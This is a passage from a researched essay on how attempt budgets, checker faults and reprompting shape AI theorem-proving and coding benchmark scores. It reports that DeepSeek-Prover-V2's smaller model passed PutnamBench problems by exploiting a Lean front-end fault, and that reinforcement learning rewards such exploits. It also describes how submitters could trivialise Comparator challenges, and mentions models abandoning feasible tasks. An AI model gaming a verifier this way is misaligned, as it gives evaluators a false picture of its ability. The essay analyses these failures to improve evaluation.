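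Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in programming tests. They used the original HumanEval tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide which programs were correct. One program was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it first converted decimals to integers. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, and failed the larger set.

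Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several models would have remained less accurate than GPT-4o with a single attempt. Stroebl and colleagues also calculated the best limit on attempts if a correct program earns one point and an accepted wrong one loses four. The limit was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though the calculation included no penalty for extra attempts. With smaller penalties for wrong programs, the best limit was often much higher. Much of the gap between models came from problems with especially poor tests.

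These models are now old, but Iyengar's analysis of the released data is still relevant. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. At Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model makes fewer mistakes even though the tests miss a larger share of them. Testers therefore have to measure a checker's error rate again for each new model.

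### Where checking in Lean can fail

Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as never accepting an incorrect proof. This is reasonable for Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks every step of a finished proof. The formal statement and the software around the kernel are less reliable.

A formal statement can be wrong in ways that make it trivial. Suppose a problem begins "let n be a negative integer", and the person translating it into Lean gives n the type `Nat`, which contains only 0, 1, 2 and so on. Lean then accepts this proof that n equals n + 1:

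```
theorem oops (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

No natural number is below zero, so the assumption `h` is impossible, and anything follows from an impossible assumption. Lean correctly accepts the proof, but the theorem doesn't apply to negative integers. Other mistakes arise because, in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so that 3 − 5 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero.

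Mistakes in a theorem's statement affect retries differently from random checking errors because they are present on every attempt. Some let the model find a proof that exploits the mistake, however reliable the kernel is. Others make the theorem false, so the model fails however many attempts it has. A benchmark with faulty statements can therefore make a model look more or less capable than it is.

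Both kinds of fault came up after the release of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025. Ren and colleagues reported that their largest model, given up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, proved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set from an undergraduate mathematics competition. They also reported that a model about a hundredth of its size proved 13 others, and presented this as an unexpected skill that emerged from reinforcement learning.

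Within a day, people in Jiang's thread noticed that two proofs printed in the paper were incomplete. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explained that a fault in the front end of Lean 4.9.0, the part that reads a file and reports errors, could hide that a proof was unfinished. The kernel never received these proofs, so it had not accepted anything false. The fault affected at least three proofs. Existing checks would have caught it, and newer versions of Lean had already fixed it.

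The larger model's result mostly held up, but the finding about the smaller model did not. In June, George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, reported in Jiang's thread that all 49 of the larger model's proofs had passed a stricter checker. Two of the statements contained mistakes that made them much too easy, so the count fell to 47 out of 657. A revised version of the paper acknowledged that the smaller model had used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems.

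The number of attempts helps explain how a model found a fault its developers didn't know about. At 1,024 attempts per problem, a single run on PutnamBench involves more than 600,000 attempts, so a fault that one attempt in 100,000 triggers will almost certainly appear. Training makes this more likely. As a participant in Rute's thread noted, reinforcement learning rewards any attempt the checker accepts, so a model that finds an exploit by chance will learn to use it.

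In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu later audited 635 released miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and another model, Kimina-Prover. All passed a kernel-level check, although 11 of Kimina-Prover's also relied on Lean's compiler, which a stricter standard would not allow. The statements were more of a concern, because an automated comparison with the original problems flagged 15.2% of the DeepSeek items in the test set as mismatched. Such a comparison can misjudge individual statements, but its overall rate was close to one that experts had found by hand.

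### What Comparator guarantees

Lean FRO's *Comparator* is a checker for proofs from people or programs that may be trying to cheat. Lean FRO is the organization that develops Lean. The tester writes a challenge file with the theorem and a `sorry` where the proof should be, and the submitter supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, which limits what code inside the file can do to the rest of the computer. It then makes three checks:

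1. The solution proves the same statement, and every definition used in that statement is the same in both files.
2. The proof uses only the axioms on the tester's list, usually Lean's standard three.
3. The kernel accepts the whole proof when Comparator runs it through again from the beginning.

The first check prevents a submitter from changing a definition to make a theorem trivial. The second excludes proofs that contain `sorry`, which counts as an extra axiom. The third catches proofs that bypassed the kernel during compilation, the kind of fault that affected DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

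Testers still have to trust the challenge file and everything it imports, the sandbox, the operating system, the proof-checking kernel and Comparator itself. They can rely less on that kernel by adding a second, independent one, nanoda, since a false proof would then have to get past both. They also must not compile the solution before running Comparator, because code inside it could alter the challenge file.

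Comparator cannot check whether the challenge file states the intended problem. Some challenges also leave a definition blank for the submitter to fill in. For example, a challenge might ask the submitter to fill the blank with "true" or "false" and prove that a conjecture is equivalent to that answer. A submitter could instead fill the blank with the conjecture itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Lean FRO therefore says that such solutions always need another check, possibly by a person.

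*Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, December 2025) described Comparator as a beta version at best. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) relied on Comparator alone to determine whether a model had solved one of its 68 open conjectures. The best model solved 3% of them. The benchmark runs Comparator in a separate container and sends it only the text of the submitted proof, so a model gains nothing by altering its own copy of Lean.

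Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of the statements from a public library of formalized conjectures and generated the other 18 automatically. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, reviewed each generated statement to check that it matched the original. A model can solve a problem by proving either the conjecture or its negation, so false conjectures are solvable too. Only human review can establish that a solution settles the intended question.

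Custom checking programs can fail in more ways. An earlier Epoch AI collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, has a separate checking program for each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom report that two problems were removed in July 2026 because the programs for checking them might have missed correct solutions. The HorizonMath benchmark checks whether a formula matches a known number to high precision, then uses a language model to reject formulas that simply contain the number. Passing such a test is good evidence that a formula is correct, but doesn't prove it.

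### Human and model graders

Many problems have no formal statement, so a person or a language model (often called a judge) has to check the attempts. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers to 500 MATH problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the right answers but also 51% of the wrong ones.

Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure cut that share by a quarter and raised the final success rate by 4.8 percentage points at 64 attempts. Current judges are probably more accurate, but a long run of attempts requires a very low error rate. To keep the chance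 of any false acceptance below 1% over 8,192 wrong attempts, a judge could accept only about one in 800,000.

Human experts cannot read that many proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a project that tested four AI systems on ten research problems whose solutions were unpublished. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. They could ask for revisions and also assessed novelty and exposition, so their verdicts were more detailed than Lean's but more subjective. If such a process passed 2% of wrong proofs, at least one of 39 wrong submissions would still pass about 55% of the time.

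The effect is much stronger in the invented case, where p is about 0.25%. Suppose a referee replaces Lean and accepts every valid proof but only 1% of invalid ones. On average, the run would stop at about attempt 80 instead of attempt 400, and the accepted proof would be invalid four times out of five.

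## Attempt budgets in theorem-proving benchmarks

A laboratory testing a theorem prover in Lean can run as many attempts as its computing resources allow. Published budgets range from a single attempt per theorem to searches with millions of steps, and papers often list the resulting scores side by side.

### miniF2F and PutnamBench

Most of these scores come from two benchmarks. miniF2F has 488 formal statements of competition and course problems, half for tuning a system and half for testing it. PutnamBench takes its problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition in the United States and Canada. The median score in that competition is typically zero out of 120, according to Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026). PutnamBench began with 640 Lean statements in 2024 and now has 672, so older papers give slightly different totals.

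A score on either benchmark is the share of statements for which the system found a proof that Lean accepted before the budget ran out. The problems all have known solutions, so a high score doesn't require new mathematics. Some Putnam problems also ask for a number or a formula. PutnamBench keeps that answer separate from the theorem, so a tester can supply it or make the system find it (Tsoukalas, 2024).

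At that time, the tested methods had together solved only one of *PutnamBench*'s 640 Lean problems. Its creators predicted in slides that progress would require significant breakthroughs, including in planning proofs. By August 2026, Logical Intelligence's Aleph had solved all 672 problems then in the benchmark. On miniF2F, ByteDance's Seed-Prover had solved 243 of the 244 test problems by July 2025. Moalla and colleagues left miniF2F out of their tests because modern models essentially saturate it, and they regard PutnamBench mainly as a test of efficiency. Most of the scores below are therefore out of date, but they show how much the attempt budget can affect results.

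### From eight searches to millions of steps

Jiang and colleagues collected miniF2F results along with the budget behind each one. This is a selection:

| Date | Prover | Budget per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2021 | Proof Artifact Co-training | 8 searches | 29.2% |
| May 2022 | HyperTree Proof Search | 64 searches | 41.0% |
| Aug 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | 32 runs × 6,400 generations | 63.5% |
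| Oct 2024 | InternLM2.5-StepProver | 256 passes × 32 states × 600 expansions | 65.9% |
| Mar 2025 | Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) | 25,600 proofs | 67.6% |
| Apr 2025 | Kimina-Prover Preview | 8,192 proofs | 80.7% |
| Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 8,192 proofs | 88.9% |
| Aug 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 1,024 proofs | 92.6% |

The three numbers for InternLM2.5-StepProver multiply to 4.9 million. Budgets and models changed together over these years, so the table can't show how much each contributed, though a few pairs of rows are suggestive. STP reached 67.6% with up to 25,600 attempts per problem. A month later, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a far larger model, solved 61.9% with one attempt per problem. Goedel-Prover-V2 then beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2's best score with an eighth of the attempts and about a twentieth of the parameters.

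Separating the two effects properly requires testing several models at several budgets each on the same problems. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-180*, ran such a test on 180 mostly graduate-level problems, three from each of 60 branches of mathematics. They used small versions of two of the provers above.

| Attempts per problem | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B | Kimina-Prover Preview 7B |
|---|---|---|
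| 8 | 27 solved (15.0%) | 20 solved (11.1%) |
| 16 | 29 solved (16.1%) | 27 solved (15.0%) |
| 24 | 33 solved (18.3%) | 28 solved (15.6%) |
| 32 | 34 solved (18.9%) | 30 solved (16.7%) |

With four times as many attempts, DeepSeek's model solved seven more problems and Kimina solved ten more. At equal budgets, DeepSeek's model solved between two and seven more problems than Kimina. The number of attempts therefore mattered about as much as the choice of model here, and a paper that compared Kimina at 24 attempts with DeepSeek's model at eight would have wrongly ranked Kimina higher. The gaps are small enough that another run might change them.

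The model mattered more in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026), which compares two sizes of Goedel-Prover-V2 on 85 PutnamBench problems. The researchers ran 256 attempts per problem with each model, then repeatedly shuffled the attempts to estimate the score at every smaller budget. They compared the models by computation instead of attempts, since each attempt by a larger model takes more computation. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 40% of the problems, while the 8-billion-parameter model solved 20% with slightly more computation. Even with all 256 attempts, the smaller model solved only 23 of the 85 problems, or 27%.

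### What one attempt can be

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover write a whole proof in each attempt. Other provers build a proof one tactic at a time, where a tactic is a single command such as `induction` or `omega` in the earlier example. The model proposes several tactics for the current goal, Lean applies each one and returns what remains to be proved, and the program chooses which of the resulting states to continue from. If a line of proof goes badly, the program can return to an earlier state without starting again. This tree search has no obvious equivalent of k.

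Li and colleagues convert a tree search into attempts with the formula

K = N × S × T,

where N is the number of parallel searches, S is the number of tactics the model proposes at each step, and T is the maximum number of steps. They ran a third prover, BFS-Prover, with one search, 32 proposals and 100 steps. By their formula, that makes K = 3,200. Yet they report its score of 4.4% as pass@32, next to provers that wrote 32 whole proofs.

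The converted figure isn't equivalent either, because it counts single tactics. If a typical proof had ten tactics, 32 whole proofs would contain 320 of them, a tenth of BFS-Prover's budget. But a prover that reasons at length before writing a proof may use far more tokens per tactic. In this case the conversion doesn't make BFS-Prover look much better, since it solved eight problems with a K of 3,200 and only 11 with a K of 10,000. Jiang and colleagues conclude that tree-search budgets generally cannot be converted to a common pass@k. The published budget for Abel, one of the provers in their survey, is 1 × 128 × 64, with no explanation of the units.

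Agents made the attempt count even less meaningful. In *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos ?* (Xue, 2026), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, Jason Rute described how the meaning of pass@n changed. It first referred to n independent attempts to write code. Researchers then applied it to tree searches, where one "attempt" might include thousands of small model calls. It returned to its original meaning when models began writing whole proofs. For agents, some papers write pass@64×1000 to mean 64 runs of up to 1,000 calls each, while others count only the runs.

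*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the PutnamBench leaderboard of January 2026, where the results of this history appear in one column:

| System | Solved (of 672) | Stated budget |
|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover | 668 | $1,400 limit, $68 on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 581 | 10 days on an H20 chip per problem |
| Hilbert | 462 | pass@1,840 on average |
| Ax-Prover | 91 | pass@1, 100 tool calls on average |
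| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 86 | pass@184 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 47 | pass@1,024 |
| STP | 8 | pass@3,200 |

Ax-Prover solved almost the same number of problems at pass@1 as Goedel-Prover-V2 did at pass@184. Even pass@1 results can differ greatly in how much work they allow per attempt. Moalla and colleagues point out that one attempt by Goedel-Architect allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan, while one attempt by AxProverBase allows 50 rounds of work. In its August 2026 run, Logical Intelligence launched Aleph once per problem at each spending limit. Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, and 37,061 times on one problem.

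### Thirty-two attempts or thirty-two repairs

A single paper can also use the same label for two procedures. *CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 778 textbook exercises in optimization and numerical mathematics. The exercises contain 1,000 gaps in total, and a model must fill every gap in an exercise to solve it. One part of the paper describes pass@32 as independent attempts. In the description of the solver, however, the model sees Lean's error messages after each failure and gets up to 32 repair turns per gap. The paper then defines the reported pass@32 as success within those 32 turns. An exercise with three gaps could therefore take 96 turns and still count as solved.

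They do print the whole curve, which few papers do:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.8% | 8.5% | 10.4% | 12.9% | 16.2% | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 7.1% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 15.4% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 8.9% | 12.3% | 14.3% | 17.0% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 3.6% | 5.5% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.3% |

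Raising the budget from one turn to 32 roughly tripled or quadrupled the scores of the four stronger models. DeepSeek scored about as high with four turns as GPT-5.4 did with 16. Gemini led at every budget up to 16 turns but came third at 32, so reporting only the 32-turn scores would have hidden its earlier lead. The lead at 32 turns was about ten exercises. A limit of a million tokens per file may have ended some runs early.

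If these are repair turns, the curve can't show how the models would do with 32 fresh retries.

### Equal tokens and equal hours

Since k has no fixed unit, a natural remedy is to give every prover the same number of tokens. Long and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 as an agent that could search Lean's library and test fragments of a proof. It had up to 40 turns per problem and solved 44% of the exercises, compared with 11.7% in the 32-turn setting. The turn limits were similar, but the agent used about 1.96 million tokens per exercise, compared with 0.26 to 0.70 million for the models in the 32-turn setting.

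The extra tokens probably explain only a small part of the gain. The agent's token use was at most about three doublings higher, and no doubling of k in the table raised GPT-5.4's score by more than 2.6 points. At that rate, three doublings would have brought it to about 19%. This estimate is rough, but it is far below 44%.

Tokens are also an uneven measure of work, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. Moalla and colleagues note that even within one model, an output token can cost 100 times as much as an input token that the provider has already processed and cached. Two attempts that use the same number of tokens can therefore differ greatly in cost.

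Equal time is easier to enforce. *MerLean-Prover* (2026) sets a default limit of four hours per problem, and Long and colleagues gave two other agents, M2F and Aristotle, eight hours on each of the same 200 exercises. After the first half hour, M2F had solved 102 and Aristotle 37, and after eight hours the totals were 143 and 125. A 30-minute limit would therefore have shown a much larger difference between the two systems than the eight-hour limit did. A time limit also doesn't account for how many machines or parallel agents each system uses.

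### Equal money

Cost in dollars combines tokens, model size and the number of machines in one figure, and it is what most users care about. Moalla and colleagues plot the number of problems solved against the spending limit, and include the cost of failures. Their program h1, using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, solved 598 PutnamBench problems in single runs at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, using the same model, solved 597 with four runs at $1.47.

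Even at a fixed budget, a model's score and its rank against other models can depend on the software that runs it. On 100 PutnamBench problems with a $20 limit, Gemini 3 Flash solved 18 in AxProverBase and 69 in h1. AxProverBase has the model write a complete new proof after each round of feedback, which is expensive, and 42% of its failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase but better in h1 for the same money.

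Dollar costs are also hard to compare, because prices depend on the billing plan and change over time. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that solved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench. It cost less than $5 per problem because its developers used a flat-rate subscription, but the same work would have cost about $29 per problem at metered prices. *LEVER* (2026) has to price a published NearAI run, which solved all 672 problems, at rates that are no longer available.

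An average cost can mislead even when prices are stable. With a limit of $100 per problem, Aleph solved 500 of the 660 problems then in the benchmark for about $23 each, according to Logical Intelligence's *aleph prover* (2025). Three weeks later, after further runs with more money, the company reported 637 solved at an average of $54. By January, it had reached 668 at an average of $68. These rounded averages imply that the second batch of 137 problems cost roughly $170 each and the next 31 about $360 each. If the company also changed its models between runs, that would account for some of the rise. The final average, for all 672, was $74, although one problem cost $1,469.

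### Whole curves and automatic tactics

A curve of problems solved against budget avoids choosing a single limit, and it would have shown both Gemini's early lead and Aristotle's slow start. But it still averages over problems and applies to one model in one program. Records for each problem give more detail. NearAI logged the tokens and time of every attempt, and *LEVER* uses these logs to rank the problems by cost. Outside the 150 most expensive, the median problem took 0.3 hours. Of the 50 most expensive, 20 needed more than one attempt, and one took five and a half days.

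Joseph Myers argued in Xue's thread that even a saturated benchmark is useful for this kind of work, because researchers can run many fresh retries on each problem and study how time, resources and approach vary.

None of these measures separates the model's work from that of Lean's built-in procedures. Li and colleagues print a theorem stating that (x + y + z)(x² + y² − z²) is zero exactly when one of the two factors is. Kimina-Prover's proof of the main step has three lines:

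```
ext ⟨x, y, z⟩
simp [mul_eq_zero]
tauto
```

The first line turns a claim about two sets of points into a claim about one point. The second applies a library lemma that a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, and the third completes the remaining logic automatically. A program with no language model could plausibly find this proof by trying standard tactics in turn.

Testers could run such a program on every statement and report its score beside the model's, much as a list of common guesses serves as a baseline for tests with short answers. This would identify the problems that need no model, but it would not measure how much the tactics contribute to the rest, since a tactic that fails on a whole theorem may prove most of its parts once a model has separated them. The baseline also has its own budget, which consists of the tactics it tries and the time allowed for each,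 and its score would rise whenever a new version of Lean came with stronger tactics.

### Search as part of theorem proving

People who build theorem provers might find this suspicion of large budgets odd, because computers have long proved theorems by search. Jiang and colleagues trace the practice to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theory Machine, described in 1956, which used rules of thumb to search for proofs in symbolic logic. Later provers such as E and Vampire work through huge numbers of consequences of a set of axioms. A mathematician who receives a valid proof from one of them has no reason to mind how many consequences it discarded along the way.

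Rute argues that generating n proofs and keeping one that Lean accepts, the procedure behind pass@n, is a practical way to prove a theorem because anyone can run Lean. In programming, an ordinary user doesn't have the hidden tests that decide the score.

This reply is right about the prover as a whole, and a k of 8,192 is not a flaw if the paper reports it. The older methods also show why the paper has to report it. Resolution, which John Alan Robinson introduced in 1965, will eventually prove any valid statement of first-order logic if the search is fair, but it may run forever on an invalid one. With no time limit, such a prover would score perfectly on valid statements.

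The comparison with older provers is less helpful for judging a language model. Vampire's search is the whole system, so nobody quotes its results as the ability of a separate component. People do quote DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 88.9% as a fact about the model, although it also depends on the attempt budget.

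## What reprompting adds beyond another try

Prompts after the first may repeat the original prompt, or they may add the failed attempt, the checker's error message, or a person's encouragement or hint. Any of these additions could raise or lower the chance that the next attempt succeeds.

The value of reprompting has to be measured against a fresh retry, because any second attempt has some chance of success. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), a small programming model solved 56.6% of 378 short tasks on its first attempt. With up to eight rounds of repair, where it was given its failed program and the test results, it reached 68.8%, an apparent gain of 12 points. With up to eight fresh retries instead, it reached 74.9%.

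### Repair from a fixed failure

Li and Li made this comparison in Lean with Qwen3.6-27B, a general-purpose model whose reasoning mode they switched off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the small version of DeepSeek's prover. Qwen received 167 miniF2F problems that it had solved less than a quarter of the time in an earlier screening, including 132 with no recorded success. DeepSeek-Prover received 137 of these problems. Thirty problems in each set used notation that the installed version of Mathlib no longer accepts, so neither model could solve them with any prompt, but the conclusions hold when they are excluded.

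In an ordinary repair loop, a model given error messages soon writes different proofs from one that isn't, so their later prompts differ in more than the messages. Li and Li avoided this by saving one of the tested model's failed proofs for each problem and using it in every prompt that included a failed attempt. They sampled four answers to each prompt and counted the problem as solved if Lean accepted any of them.

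A fresh retry prompt contained the theorem and a one-line instruction. The repair prompts added the failure notice and then the failed proof, its error message, or both. As controls, Li and Li replaced the error message with one from another problem, chosen at random or to match the original in type and length. In another control, they replaced the failed proof with a failed proof of a different theorem.

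| Added to the theorem and instruction | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh retry) | 45 | 34 |
| Failure notice | 33 | 35 |
| Notice, own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, own failed proof, its error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, own failed proof, matched wrong message | 27 | 12 |
| Notice, another theorem's failed proof | 42 | 33 |
| Notice, error message only | 41 | 30 |
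| Notice, matched wrong message only | 47 | 32 |

On Qwen, fresh retries solved 45 problems and full repair solved 40, a difference too small to settle which is better. Repair produced almost as many valid proofs, 106 against 110 out of 668 attempts, but they covered fewer problems. On DeepSeek-Prover, fresh retries did clearly better, solving 34 problems against 12 for full repair.

Most of the harm came from showing a model its own failed proof. Qwen then copied that proof exactly in 16.6% of its attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. None of the copies passed, since Lean had already rejected them. When the prompt contained a failed proof of another theorem instead, the models almost never copied their own failed proofs and the solve rates recovered, so the harm was not simply due to a longer prompt.

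Attempts wasted on copying the failed proof could explain most of DeepSeek-Prover's loss. With only the failure notice, 16.8% of its attempts were valid. If copies had replaced 60.8% of those attempts at random, the rate would have dropped to 6.6%, and it actually dropped to 4.6%. For Qwen, the same calculation gives a drop from 12.1% to 10.1%, but the rate actually fell to 5.4%. Qwen must also have done worse on the attempts that weren't exact copies, many of which stayed close to the failed proof. Li and Li do not claim that copying caused the losses.

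When the failed proof was in the prompt, adding its error message raised Qwen's total from 18 to 40. A matched message from another problem raised it only to 27, so the model was using the correct message's content. But most of the gain from the correct message came from 50 problems whose saved proof was in the syntax of Lean 3, an obsolete version of the language. The total rose from 8 to 25 on those problems and from 10 to 15 on the other 117.

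DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from its error messages, possibly because Mathlib had changed. In 18 of its saved failures, the error was an unknown name. All 18 names were valid in the 2024 version of Mathlib, but the maintainers had since renamed them. An error message that reports an unknown name is little help to a model that wasn't trained on the new name.

### Sixty-four attempts in a row

Li and Li also ran ordinary repair loops in which the failures accumulated. They chose 11 hard problems for each model and ran the loop ten times on each problem, with up to 64 attempts per run. For comparison, they estimated pass@64 from 640 fresh attempts at each problem.

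On Qwen, fresh retries solved 62.8% and repair 44.5%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 41.8 points in favour of fresh retries to 5.3 points in favour of repair, so this result is unresolved too. On DeepSeek-Prover, fresh retries solved 75.3% and repair 24.5%, with a 95% interval of 34.5 to 66.4 points in favour of fresh retries.

The intervals are wide because there were only 11 problems per model, and more runs on the same problems would not have made them much narrower. The two models' sets share only two problems, so the results are weak evidence of which model is better or how either would do on an ordinary test.

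About two thirds of Qwen's attempts in the repair runs exactly repeated a proof it had already tried. When Li and Li kept the error messages in the history but left out the failed proofs, exact repeats vanished and the model solved 63.6%, about the same as with fresh retries. DeepSeek-Prover solved 67.3% in that setting, and 81.8% when the messages came from other problems. It is hard to argue from these numbers that the messages were guiding the model, although messages from other problems are unlikely to be better than the right ones in general, and the difference was not significant in one of the two statistical tests.

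Comparing by number of attempts favors repair, because each repair prompt includes the history of earlier attempts. Qwen read about 9,100 tokens per repair attempt and 115 per fresh retry. With a limit of 200,000 input and output tokens combined per run, repair trailed fresh retries by 26 points on Qwen and 74 on DeepSeek-Prover, although the two statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the Qwen gap could be chance. When only output tokens counted, repair matched fresh retries on Qwen at 20,000 tokens but still trailed by 28 points on DeepSeek-Prover at 5,000. A comparison in dollars would probably fall between these two, because cached input is cheap.

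### Where repair does better

Earlier programming studies found a milder form of the same weakness. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with writing the same number of fresh programs on 300 tasks. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, its solve rate was 1.05 times that of fresh retries. When it wrote two programs and made ten repairs of each, the ratio was 0.97. A repair tends to stay close to the original program, so starting from ten different programs helps more than revising one program ten times.

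Verma measured this closeness directly and found that small models returned a nearly identical program in 33–68% of repairs, compared with 2–14% of fresh retries. Seeing a failed program also hurt the better models less. The weakest model, which solved 20% of tasks on its first attempt, lost 13.8 points, while the strongest, which solved 71%, lost 1.9. Verma's explanation is that a good model's failed program is a better starting point. Six configurations of small models are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that much stronger models might gain from repair.

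The evidence on stronger models is mixed. In *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026) compared 32 fresh attempts with up to 32 rounds of repair on 14 models, with only the latest failure in the repair prompt. On 50 miniF2F problems, repair scored an average of 7.7 points higher than fresh attempts. On 50 problems from miniCTX, where new definitions and lemmas come before each theorem, it scored 1.4 points lower. With repair, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 8 points on miniF2F and 22 on miniCTX, while Gemini 3 Flash gained 20 points on miniF2F but lost 24 on miniCTX.

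Klingner and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that repair consistently beats fresh retries. Many of the differences amount to three or four problems, since each problem is worth two points. Two of the models also scored the same with 32 fresh attempts as with one, probably because the temperature setting had not taken effect. For those two, the study in effect compared repair with a single attempt.

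*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, which introduced AxProverBase, reports a much larger advantage from reprompting. On 100 PutnamBench problems, several leading models of the time each solved about 5% within 20 fresh attempts. Adding a repair loop to Claude Opus 4.5 produced the largest gain of any component, even when the model saw only its latest failure. With 50 rounds, library search, the model's own notes and a larger reasoning allowance, AxProverBase solved 54.7% of the full benchmark in single runs.

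Such a gain is plausible for long proofs. Suppose a proof has ten separate parts and the model gets each one right half the time. Fresh attempts get all ten right about once in 1,000 tries. If the model instead keeps the parts Lean accepts and rewrites only the rest, it finishes in about five rounds on average. AxProverBase allows roughly this, because the model can leave a `sorry` in an unfinished part and Lean reports what remains to be proved there.

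But if a proof rests on an idea that cannot work, rewriting its parts will never finish it, while a fresh attempt might start with a better idea. Repair should therefore help most when the plan is sound and the mistakes are local. Many miniF2F proofs are short enough to write in one go, which may be part of the reason Li and Li saw no benefit. They also gave their models no search tools and included the old attempts in full. In AxProverBase, replacing a record of the last five attempts with the model's own short notes led to about 7% more proofs at a 20% lower total cost.

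Training can also make a model better at repairing proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learned mainly to write a whole proof at once. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes a prover that also learned to correct its proofs from Lean's error messages. *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) describes models trained to repair deliberately broken versions of correct proofs, given the error message.

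*OProver* (2026) has the fairest test of a trained system. It fixes the total budget and varies how much goes to repair, from many short runs to fewer runs with more rounds each. On most benchmarks, scores rose as the number of rounds per run increased, up to 16. On PutnamBench, the hardest, about eight rounds was best, since a run that starts badly may never recover, and with too few runs there may be no better start among the others. The paper also reports that removing the error messages cut the larger model's PutnamBench score from 11.3% to 7.0%. This comparison is less useful because it also removed every round after the first, so the model had fewer attempts.

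*Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) provides even less evidence, from a single Putnam problem that repair solved in five rounds after ten fresh attempts had failed. Even if each fresh attempt had a 20% chance of success, all ten would fail about one time in nine.

*Compile to Compress* (2026) treats fresh retries as draws from one fixed distribution of possible proofs, and each round of repair as a draw from a new distribution that depends on the last failure. The success rate can therefore rise or fall during a run of repairs. A model that succeeds on its 30th round of repair may have had almost no chance of writing that proof from the original prompt, or it may have had a good chance but been held back for 29 rounds by its first mistake. The round number alone isn't enough to tell which.

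### Encouragement

In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* states that if no single edge of a network is the only link between two parts of it, the network has a collection of closed loops that together use each edge exactly twice. In the wire frame of a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection, because every edge borders two faces.

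OpenAI also released the instructions, as *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. They allowed the model to use up to 64 agents, which are copies of the model working on the problem in parallel. The model had to start with a wide range of approaches, keep most agents unaware of the current favourite, and have other agents look for errors in every candidate proof. It could not return with partial results or an explanation of why the problem is hard, and it had to spend at least eight hours on the problem before considering giving up.

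GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved the problem in just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. If all 64 agents ran throughout, their combined work could exceed 60 hours.

Such prompts may help by overcoming a model's habit of giving up. Goedecke (2026), in *AI models need moral support to make discoveries*, argues that models often underrate what they can do. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, declined to write out the 1,023 simple moves that solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, saying it was impossible to produce so many by hand. Goedecke also describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos repeatedly trying to abandon a search for a weakness in AES, a widely used encryption standard, until its users told it to keep looking. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, mathematicians have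 also seen models try to avoid an open problem by pointing out that people have failed to solve it.

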